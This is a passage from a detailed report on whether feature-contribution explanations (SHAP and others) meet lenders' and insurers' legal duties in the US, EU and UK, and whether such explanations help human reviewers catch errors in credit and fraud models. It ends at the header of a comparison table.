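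IBM's BRCG entry came first in the practical evaluation. Arya and colleagues report that it had two rules of three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. In this evaluation, FICO gave data scientists the explanations and asked them to predict the model's outputs, which they weren't shown. Correct predictions counted for 70% of an entry's score and speed for 30%. FICO didn't publish the scores, so it's unclear how far ahead IBM was.

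This test rewards explanations that let people quickly work out what a model will do, but it doesn't test whether they can tell when the model is wrong. A data scientist who applied IBM's two rules perfectly would get full marks for accuracy while repeating the model's mistakes on 28% of borrowers. A loan officer needs to notice some of those mistakes, and reproducing the model's output is at most a first step towards that.

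### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice its mistakes. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Participants saw an apartment's details and a model's estimate, then gave their own estimate. Some also saw the model's formula. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The model's estimates were the same in every version, except for one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour would come from the presentation.

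The two-feature model was

$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000$$

For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, this gives $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. The study tested how far participants would move away from that inflated figure.

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the design | People who saw the formula |
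|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Corrected the estimate less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble typical US prices | Corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, the skill that the FICO challenge rewarded. But on ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following the model would have made them more accurate on average.

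Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and the effect of the warning supports this. They recommend telling users when a case is unusual, asking for their own estimate first, and showing the formula only on request. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with a linear model, so experienced loan officers might do better. The invented apartment also had no true price, although $700,000 for two extra bathrooms is clearly too much.

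The researchers themselves used the model's readable formula to design the unusual apartments, because it showed them that the model would overvalue bathrooms. A lender's developers could look for weaknesses in the same way before launch, when they have time to study the whole model, but an analyst with a queue of applications may gain less from seeing it.

### Which problems would remain?

| Problem with post-hoc contributions | With a readable model |
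|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME disagree, or another run changes the bars | Disappears, because the model needs no post-hoc explainer |
| A contribution's sign doesn't reveal whether the score rises or falls with the feature | Disappears if the reader can see the rule or curve |
| The chart conceals interactions | Disappears if the model lists them separately |
| Results depend on the reference population | Remains for any ranked list of reasons, because a value is high or low only compared with something |
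| Retraining changes the reasons | Remains, because several readable models may fit equally well |
| Proxies and selective labels | Remain, because they come from the data |
| Incorrect inputs | Remain, but may be easier to trace |

In slides from 2021, Rudin warns that anyone who uses a black box assumes that the dataset is trustworthy and that people entered the information correctly. Users of a readable model make the same assumptions. The zero that stood for "never paid late" could cause errors in a readable model as well as in a neural network, but a developer who can read the model is more likely to notice the problem.

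Even the two-clause rule is only partly readable by Rudin's definition. One of its inputs is FICO's summary of the credit record, which is a black box because FICO keeps the formula secret.

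## What must lenders and insurers explain, and do contributions supply it?

US lenders must tell every rejected applicant why they were rejected. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision, and a law on AI will add duties for credit decisions from December 2027. Insurers mostly have weaker duties, and the AI law doesn't cover some of their decisions.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

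Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, lenders must tell rejected applicants why. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision.

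*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

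A ranked list of contributions suits this duty well, and one of the commentary's methods for choosing reasons is close to calculating contributions. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a linear score, each shortfall is the factor's contribution measured against that group.

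A lender may lawfully compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who barely passed, and the choice can change the reasons given in the notice. The earlier applicant used 28% of the card limit, which was below the average for all applicants, so card use would not appear as a reason in that comparison. It could appear if the lender compared the applicant with people who barely passed and they used less than 28%.

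These methods assume a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. A neural network doesn't assign such points, so lenders use Shapley values instead. The commentary accepts other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but a lender with a neural network has no factor points to compare those results with. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that the law sets no measure or threshold for accuracy either. In FinRegLab's tests with Stanford, many tools that used SHAP performed well but some did not, so a lender can't show that a notice is accurate just by naming SHAP as the method.

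### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. According to FinRegLab, the CFPB also told lenders in that year's circular to validate how they produce those reasons, and suggested that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders could pick reasons from the regulation's sample checklist when none of the listed reasons was accurate or specific. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that uses education to forecast income, for which the circular indicated that "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

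The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders therefore no longer have the bureau's explicit advice to validate their explanation methods, but the regulation and its commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) identifies three major changes, none of which concerns these notices. One removes liability under the regulation for "disparate impact", where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

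### When a person makes part of the decision

The commentary also determines which part of a lender's process the reasons must come from:

| What led to the refusal | What the notice must describe |
|---|---|
| The score | Factors in the score |
| An automatic rule, such as refusing anyone with a past bankruptcy | The factor that triggered the rule |
| A loan officer, after the score passed | Factors the officer reviewed |
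| A loan officer, after the score fell in a grey band | Factors from both the score and the review |

A contribution list is enough only in the first case. In the third, the notice has to give the officer's factors even if the model used some of the same ones. An overlay that offers ready-made reason codes can lead to mistakes here. An officer who refuses a loan because an employer couldn't confirm the applicant's job might accept the suggested code, "Card balances high relative to limits", and the notice would then be false. Asking officers to write down their own reasons before they see the codes would make this less likely.

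FICO's summary, a score from another company, might well top the chart for applicant 1272, but stating only that an applicant's credit score is too low isn't specific enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose a credit score that it used and usually up to four key factors behind it. Under the commentary, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA. If late payments were the reason for the refusal, the lender's own statement of reasons has to include them.

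### How much detail helps an applicant?

FinRegLab describes a tension between using the notices to find errors and using them to plan another application. To find an error, a person needs to know exactly which record counted against them. A broader category may be more useful for planning, because the model may change before they reapply or they may go to another lender.

Lenders often combine related features into one reason. This makes notices more consistent when several features carry nearly the same information, and leaves room for other factors. But a model with 1,500 features requires far more compression than one with 15, and gives a lender more opportunity to hide a feature. One solution is to give both the category and the record, such as "Late payments: one card payment more than 30 days late in March". The regulation doesn't require that much detail, but FinRegLab reports that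 some lenders already provide more than they must.

Even a correct category can lead an applicant to do the wrong thing. In a complex model, using more of a credit limit may raise one borrower's risk and lower another's, so an applicant can't learn from "use of available credit" whether to use more or less. Interactions between features can also mislead applicants. FinRegLab imagines a model in which late mortgage payments are much more serious on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. If the notice lists the late payments and the balance separately, an applicant might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other debts.

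Some stakeholders want notices to explain how to qualify next time. FinRegLab and its academic partners asked the companies in their study for a small set of changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each rejected consumer approved within a year. The companies recommended an average of about eight changes, even for the relatively simple models. The sample wasn't limited to people who had narrowly missed approval, which probably raised the number. Still, the result suggests that many applicants couldn't expect approval after acting on a short list of reasons.

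The duty to disclose also affects which features lenders use. Some lenders told FinRegLab they had left out browser-cookie data, even though it predicted default, partly because of how applicants and regulators might react.

### What Europe's top court requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) considered whether this restriction covers a credit score that one company calculates and another uses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

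The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. That court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

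The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions can still apply to a credit score even if a loan officer signs off at the end. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The CJEU's later case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with the content of the explanation. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit.

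The CJEU ruled that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had instead wanted the agency to disclose its formula and the value the customer had received for each factor, which would have been close to a contribution list.

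That is a counterfactual, which contributions don't supply. They could still form part of the explanation, since the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions how the company used the data as well as which data it used. But they must describe the assessment that led to the refusal. The Court held that the agency must explain any difference between that assessment and the one it had disclosed. A national law can't simply exempt trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

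### One chart and two letters

The invented applicant in the earlier example of reason codes had six features that raised the log-odds of default, from a missed payment (+0.60) down to fixed-payment loans (+0.20). Two of the six, card balances and cards close to their limit, reflected heavy card use. If the score alone led to the refusal, and the lender has tested its explainer, a US notice could read:

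> We are unable to approve your application for a home equity line of credit. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Missed payment in the past year
> 2. Card balances high relative to limits
> 3. Number of recent requests for credit
> 4. Length of credit history

The second reason covers both card features. The regulation's sample checklist has no good match for it, so the lender has to write its own phrase under "Other". The nearest entry, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", would be false because this model doesn't use income. The lender also has to decide whether the fixed-payment loans were a principal reason. The full letter would include a notice about discrimination and details of the credit report.

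An explanation for the GDPR needs facts that aren't on the chart, such as the cut-off and the results of running the model again with different data. Suppose that the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 20%:

> Our computer system refused your application because it estimated a 27% risk that you would fall seriously behind on payments, and our limit is 20%. The system used your payment record, card balances and limits, recent requests for credit, age of accounts, other loans and court records. The missed payment in March raised the estimate most. Without it, the estimate would have been 15% and we would have approved the loan. If your card balances had been 35% of your limits instead of 70%, the estimate would have been 22%, which is still too high. You can send us your comments, contest the decision, or ask a member of staff to review it.

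The two card features together contributed almost as much as the missed payment, but in this example only removing the missed payment would have changed the decision. The Court hasn't approved a standard letter, so a regulator might want more than this. The US and GDPR duties also arise at different times. A US lender must send reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, while this GDPR explanation answers a request for access.

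### Insurance decisions in the US states

The ECOA covers credit but not insurance. For home and motor insurance, many states have adopted a model law on the use of credit information from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. An insurer that charges more because of someone's credit record must describe up to four of the main factors, and "poor credit history" is too general. A contribution list can supply those factors, and the insurer doesn't have to explain the rest of the premium under this law. The earlier $720 motor premium depended only on age and address, so the law wouldn't require the insurer to explain it.

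State laws on claims generally require insurers to give a reasonable explanation when they refuse to pay. In the earlier case, the explanation should say that the garage never carried out the repair and cite the relevant policy term, not list the feature contributions that led to the referral.

The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which many states have adopted, says these existing laws also cover decisions made with AI. It calls for a written programme for governing and testing AI systems, including those from vendors, but prescribes no explanation method. Colorado adds requirements for insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits. Its governance regulation applied first to life insurers and since 2025 has also covered private motor and health insurers. All of these insurers need a process for answering complaints that gives people enough information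 to act on an adverse decision. A ranked list of features may not be enough, because the top feature could be one that nobody can change.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act treats as high-risk any system for assessing people's creditworthiness or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, an exception that also appears in *Recital 58*. According to the law firm William Fry, fraud detection must be the system's primary intended purpose, so a lender couldn't avoid the rules by adding a fraud warning to a model that mainly assesses creditworthiness.

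These categories exclude pricing for motor, home and travel insurance. They also exclude claims handling, even for life and health insurance, because the insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing. Neither the $720 premium nor the motor claim's fraud score of 0.71 would come from a high-risk system. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, notes in its factsheet *The AI Act and Its Application in the Insurance Sector* that existing insurance regulation still applies to new technology. The GDPR also applies if the insurer makes a significant decision automatically.

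Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Unlike the GDPR's restriction, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a loan officer's decision based partly on a score. A contribution list can help describe the main elements, but it doesn't show whether the officer followed the score or what else they considered.

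The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to credit and to life and health insurance. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

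### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the GDPR restriction. Companies can now automate significant decisions more freely, but the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in it. A lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency must identify the agency, but UK credit rules don't require it to list its reasons, as US rules do. The financial regulator's Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate in a way customers can understand.

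A ranked list would satisfy these duties to different degrees:

| Duty | Specific | Accurate | Intelligible | Tied to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusal | Yes, with precise phrases | If tested | Yes | Only if the score decided |
| US insurance price based on credit data | Yes, with precise phrases | If tested | Yes | Only for the credit data |
| US claim refusal | No | For the referral only | Not as a reason for refusal | No |
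| Colorado insurance complaint | Only if it shows what the person can do | If tested | In plain words | Only if the model decided |
| GDPR explanation | Needs the data used and their effect | If it describes the model used | Not as raw numbers | Needs the cut-off or a counterfactual |
| AI Act explanation | Partly | If tested | In plain words | Needs the officer's part |
| UK automated decision | Partly | If tested | In plain words | Needs the outcome and any rules applied |

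### Human oversight without evidence of error detection

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

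A bank could provide all of this and still have officers who miss the model's mistakes. Suppose two officers each review 100 applications, and the model is wrong about 28 of them. One officer accepts every output, while the other corrects 15 errors and leaves the correct outputs alone. Both took the same course, use the same screen and have the same power to override, so the bank's records of its training and procedures would be identical for both. A regulator could argue that the first officer's oversight isn't effective, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

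The right to human intervention under the GDPR has the same limitation. A reviewer who re-examines applicant 1272 may see the same misleading zero in the field for months since the last late payment, and make the same mistake as the first officer. Override rates do not show whether a review was done well, as the first section explained. The finding in SCHUFA that banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases was evidence that the score largely determined the decision, not that anyone had reviewed it badly.

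A supervisor who wanted evidence could ask the bank to test its officers on past loans with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong. The bank would count how many of the model's errors the officers corrected and how many of its correct outputs they overrode.

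## Do analysts catch more errors when they see contributions?

Researchers have run tests much like the one a supervisor might ask a bank to run, giving people cases with known answers, changing the explanation on the screen and counting the mistakes. In four recent experiments on credit and fraud decisions, explanations did not reliably make people more accurate. In two of them, people who saw more about the model's reasoning caught fewer of its errors. But the researchers identified only five of the roughly 9,500 participants as professional analysts.

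### What a fair test needs

An experiment has to include people who see the model's score without an explanation. If researchers only compare people who see both the score and the chart with people who see just the case file, they can't tell whether the chart or the score made the difference. The cases must also include some the model got wrong, because a reviewer who accepts every output will make no errors on a sample of correct ones.

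Even then, overall accuracy can hide what happened. Here is an invented example in which reviewers see 100 cases and the model is wrong about 28:

| | Score only | Score and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 72 | 66 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 28 | 9 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The chart made these reviewers more willing to accept any output, right or wrong. They made four more correct decisions when the output was right and four fewer when it was wrong, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the chart had no effect. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs.

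The share of fraud in the test cases can also change which display looks best. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro, who took part in the Feedzai study described earlier, had previously worked on two smaller experiments with professional fraud analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three analysts reviewed a sample of transactions, half of them fraudulent. Real fraud is much rarer. Suppose analysts catch 90% of frauds and clear 75% of honest transactions with one display, and catch 60% and clear 98% with another. If half the transactions are fraudulent, the first display gives higher accuracy, 82.5% against 79%. If only 1% are fraudulent, the second does, 98% against 75%. The researchers measured the share of frauds caught and the share of honest transactions flagged, which don't depend on the mix in this way.

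The follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), also used only three analysts, so one person's habits can shift the whole result. It compared three levels of information: the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation. LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree-based models, produced the explanations. The researchers also predicted that explanations from an ad hoc method would do worse than those from established ones. Testing this is useful because if analysts do equally well with a meaningless chart, the chart's content can't be what helps them.

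### The Feedzai and Porto experiment

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger test with the overlay described in the first section. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews, about 100 each. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases came from a private card-fraud dataset and four public datasets on HELOC borrowers, German loan applicants, personal income and health risks in pregnancy. For four of the five datasets, fewer than one participant in seven claimed to know the subject.

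Participants saw some cases without an explanation and others with a chart based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value. The layout stayed the same, and participants didn't know which version they saw. For each case they chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

The table lists the eight versions by the values they substitute for unrevealed features. The results are odds ratios, so a figure above 1 means the odds rose. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with cases that had no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

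| Source of the values filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average of every feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real cases (marginal sampling) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real cases, with each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Real cases similar to this one (conditional sampling) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
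| Changed versions of this case with a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases that received a chosen output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy figures differs reliably from 1. Confidence rose most with conditional sampling, changed versions of the case and the average baseline. A figure of 1.58 means that a reviewer who would have called 40% of decisions "strong" without a chart would call about 51% "strong" with one.

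The accuracy figures are imprecise. For conditional sampling, the standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time without a chart, this range runs from 67% to 81% with one. The experiment therefore can't rule out a benefit or a harm large enough to matter to a lender, but any benefit was too small or too inconsistent to detect in 3,735 reviews. The professionals typically worked about 12% faster than the other participants, but they weren't measurably more accurate.

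Good results on fidelity tests didn't make a chart clearer. The zero baseline, which won the earlier deletion test, had the worst clarity rating, and participants often found the winner of the insertion test confusing too (the last row of the table). When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual cases, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Charts that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. A developer can use these tests to find faults in an explainer, but choosing a chart for analysts requires a trial with analysts.

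### Confidence is not the same as deference

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Their concern is reasonable, because an analyst who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or phone the garage. If the analyst is more confident but no more accurate, some of those skipped checks would have caught errors.

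But a rise in confidence doesn't measure how often people accept wrong outputs, because a reviewer can also feel more confident about overriding the model. To find out which happened, the researchers would have to compare decisions on right and wrong outputs, with and without a chart, and they haven't published that comparison.

In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the odds of a correct decision fell to about a fifth for each one-unit rise in the measure of the model's error. Reviewers may have been accepting the model's mistakes, or the cases the model got wrong may have been hard for everyone. If charts encourage reviewers to defer to the model, accuracy should fall more steeply with model error when reviewers see a chart. The team has published all 3,735 measurements, so another researcher could check this without recruiting participants.

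Five of the seven researchers are affiliated with Feedzai, and the experiment used the company's fraud data and review system. But the company had no obvious commercial reason to want to find that explanations don't improve decisions.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured reliance more directly. In the study, 306 people each made ten loan decisions. They first decided alone from 11 features, then saw the model's output and could change their answer. The model was correct on 70% of the loans.

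One group saw the output with no explanation. The other four groups could also see SHAP contributions, the smallest change that would reverse the output, a decision path and a plot of one feature's general effect, and could rerun the model with changed values. One of these four groups used a dashboard, and another used a chatbot with fixed questions. The third used a chatbot that also referred back to the features each person had named as important, and the fourth used a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4.

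| Group | Accuracy | Agreed with the model | Right outputs accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 74% | 76% | 30% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 86% | 15% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 67% | 89% | 90% | 13% |
| Chatbot that referred to the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 87% | 7% |

He and colleagues report accuracy and agreement, and simple arithmetic then gives the share of right outputs accepted and of errors caught. Write $C$ for a group's accuracy and $A$ for its rate of agreement. Agreeing with a right output adds to both, so $C-A$ equals the errors caught minus the errors accepted. Together, those two amount to 30% of all cases, because the model was wrong that often. Therefore

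$$\text{errors caught}=\frac{0.30+C-A}{2}$$

For the group without explanations, this is (0.30 + 0.62 − 0.74)/2 = 0.09, so the group caught 9 of the 30 errors in every 100 cases. The published averages are rounded, so the percentages in the table could be off by a point or two.

The differences in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the five-point gain with the fixed-question chatbot may be real. Agreement with the model rose significantly in all four groups given explanations. People accepted more of the model's right outputs and more of its wrong ones, much as in the invented example above.

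The group without explanations wasn't good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rejecting 30% of the wrong outputs but also 24% of the right ones. The dashboard group rejected 15% of the wrong outputs and 14% of the right ones. The GPT-4 group rejected right outputs more often than wrong ones, at 13% and 7%. The explanations seem to have made people trust the outputs more in general without helping them judge whether a particular output was right.

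He and colleagues base their own measures of reliance on each person's initial answer. When people were initially right and the model was wrong, those without an explanation kept their answer 57% of the time. The share fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with GPT-4. When the model was right and the person was initially wrong, the share who switched rose from 35% without an explanation to 60% with the fixed-question chatbot, the only significant improvement of this kind.

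More time with the explanations didn't lead to more scrutiny. The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations, but was worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features with the largest SHAP contributions. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people think they understand a system better than they do. A fluent answer from a chatbot could strengthen that belief.

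This experiment can't separate the effect of contributions from that of the other explanations, because participants had to open at least two kinds for each loan. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group to the registered plan later. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might describe the contributions more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive.

### Contributions compared with other explanations

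Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used the same public loan dataset but gave each group only one kind of explanation. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and divided them into six groups:

- no help from a model
- the model's output, its confidence in that output and its overall accuracy
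- the same information with three similar past applications
- the same information with a chart of SHAP contributions
- the same information with an if-then rule
- the same information with three counterfactuals from DiCE

Participants practised on eight loans and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged eight more without feedback, for a small bonus per correct decision. The screen showed the model's accuracy on the full test set, 83%, but the model was right about only five of these eight loans because Cau and Spano deliberately included extra errors to see which participants would follow them.

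Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it didn't do so reliably. Its estimated odds ratio was 1.40 (p = 0.035), and counterfactuals had a slightly larger ratio of 1.48 (p = 0.015). Neither result met the stricter threshold of 0.01, which Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Both ratios are relative to a group that had no help from a model, so they combine the effect of the explanation with that of the model output shown beside it, and don't show how much the chart added.

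In an exploratory analysis, the usual reading of the regression is that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. If that holds up, counterfactuals helped people catch errors without making them reject good outputs, which no other explanation in these experiments achieved overall. Cau and Spano describe the result more cautiously, as better accuracy overall with possible confusion when the output was right. With about 48 people in each group and three wrong outputs per person, the result could be due to chance, especially as one of many comparisons.

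A plausible reason for it, though, is that a counterfactual shows a change to the input that would alter the model's decision, and a person can sometimes see that the change is absurd. A contribution chart reveals less about the model, since different models produced identical bars in the earlier examples.

Participants also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart, though one person who saw SHAP contributions wanted to know "how the weights were generated". As in the Feedzai experiment, the explanation people found easiest to understand was not clearly the most helpful, so a lender shouldn't choose an overlay by asking analysts which they like.

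### Can consumers spot a bad credit decision?

The largest experiment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each person saw a profile of the applicant, a decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. Participants earned money for correct answers.

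Everyone judged the same five decisions. Two were correct and three were wrongful rejections, each with a different fault:

- **Incorrect data.** The lender's records included a debt-collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist.
- **Reliance on one feature.** The algorithm considered only the applicant's debt-collection record and ignored an income of £180,000 and low card use.
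- **A missing feature.** The algorithm ignored an income of £280,000.

The researchers compared four explanations. The control group saw a table of all the available data, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item, but nothing about how the algorithm used the data. A second group's table covered only the features the algorithm had used, and gave each feature's value for the applicant, its importance and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval. In an example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), an applicant's four debt-collection accounts are "most important" and have decreased the likelihood of approval. This table is essentially a contribution chart in words. A third group saw the same table with averages and sources added, and a fourth also saw the exact rule behind the decision.

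The table below gives the share of correct judgments in the control group and the change in percentage points for the others:

| Decision | All data (control) | Features used | Features used, averages and sources | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
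| Missing feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |

People accepted the correct decisions equally often whichever explanation they saw. For wrong decisions, the effect of the explanation depended on the type of error. When the data was incorrect, the list of features slightly reduced the share of people who missed the error, from about 7.5% to 5%. When the algorithm's reasoning was wrong, the list made people miss the error more often, and this effect was considerably larger.

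The missing income shows how this can happen. The annex reproduces the explanation that listed the features used and their averages. It includes the applicant's late payment, high card use and small share of credit repaid, all of which counted against approval, but not income. People could still find the £280,000 in the profile, but the explanation drew their attention to other features. The control group's table included income and the average for past applicants, £43,166, which made it easier to see that the rejection was odd. A contribution chart can have the same weakness, because under marginal sampling a feature that the model ignores gets no bar.

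Belton and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. Additional information may make the error harder to notice, or it may encourage people to check whether the lender followed its rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. The effect of adding the rule supports the second explanation. Where the algorithm had relied on one feature, adding the rule reduced correct challenges by a further 12 points, even though it showed plainly what the algorithm had done. The apartment experiments had a similar result when the formula was visible.

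Better understanding of the algorithm didn't prevent this. The three groups that saw which features the algorithm used were 16 to 18 points better than the control group at identifying the change most likely to lead to approval. They were also four to six points more likely to say they would feel confident challenging a decision they thought was wrong, but they challenged fewer of the wrong decisions. (The question concerned their willingness to disagree in general, so it isn't a rating of their certainty about each case.)

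A lender can learn only a limited amount from this experiment. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show what happens without one. The participants were judging their own rejections, so they had a reason to challenge them that a loan officer doesn't have. Someone who challenged every rejection would have got four of the five decisions right, almost the same as the control group's average.

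The right answers are also debatable. Belton and colleagues called a rejection wrong if it conflicted with a prediction from their own simplified model, built on credit records. But a cautious lender might reasonably refuse someone with a £180,000 income and a recent debt-collection account. Participants could verify only one of the three errors, the one in the data, and it was also the only one the list of features helped them find.

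### What an analyst knows that a participant doesn't

In the loan experiments, participants saw the same 11 features as the model. To catch an error, they had to weigh those features better than the model did, though they had little experience of lending. Even an accurate explanation of the model's output can't add evidence about a loan beyond those features.

Analysts often have other evidence, such as the phone log that corrected the reporting delay in the motor claim. A chart could direct their attention to a fact worth checking. None of the four experiments tested whether professionals use charts this way. The closest evidence is the FCA's incorrect-data case, in which participants could compare the explanation with a profile they knew to be true.

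None of them involved insurance claims, claim handlers or underwriters either. The nearest equivalent is Feedzai's experiment on card-fraud data, but its participants had to decide from the screen, whereas someone investigating a motor claim can inspect the car. An insurer would learn more about whether charts help its investigators from a test on its own past claims, in which investigators could request the documents they normally use.

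Earlier research doesn't settle the question. In their review, Cau and Spano describe an experiment on income predictions in which similar cases made people more accurate when the model was right, while contributions tended to make them accept more of the model's errors. Another experiment, on predictions of reoffending, found that contributions supported understanding and well-judged trust among people who knew something about the subject. This is perhaps the best reason to expect more from experienced analysts than from the public. The five professionals in the Feedzai study did not stand out for accuracy, but five people are too few to decide the question.

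The results can't simply be averaged, because the experiments compared explanations with different alternatives:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Comparison | Effect on accuracy | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
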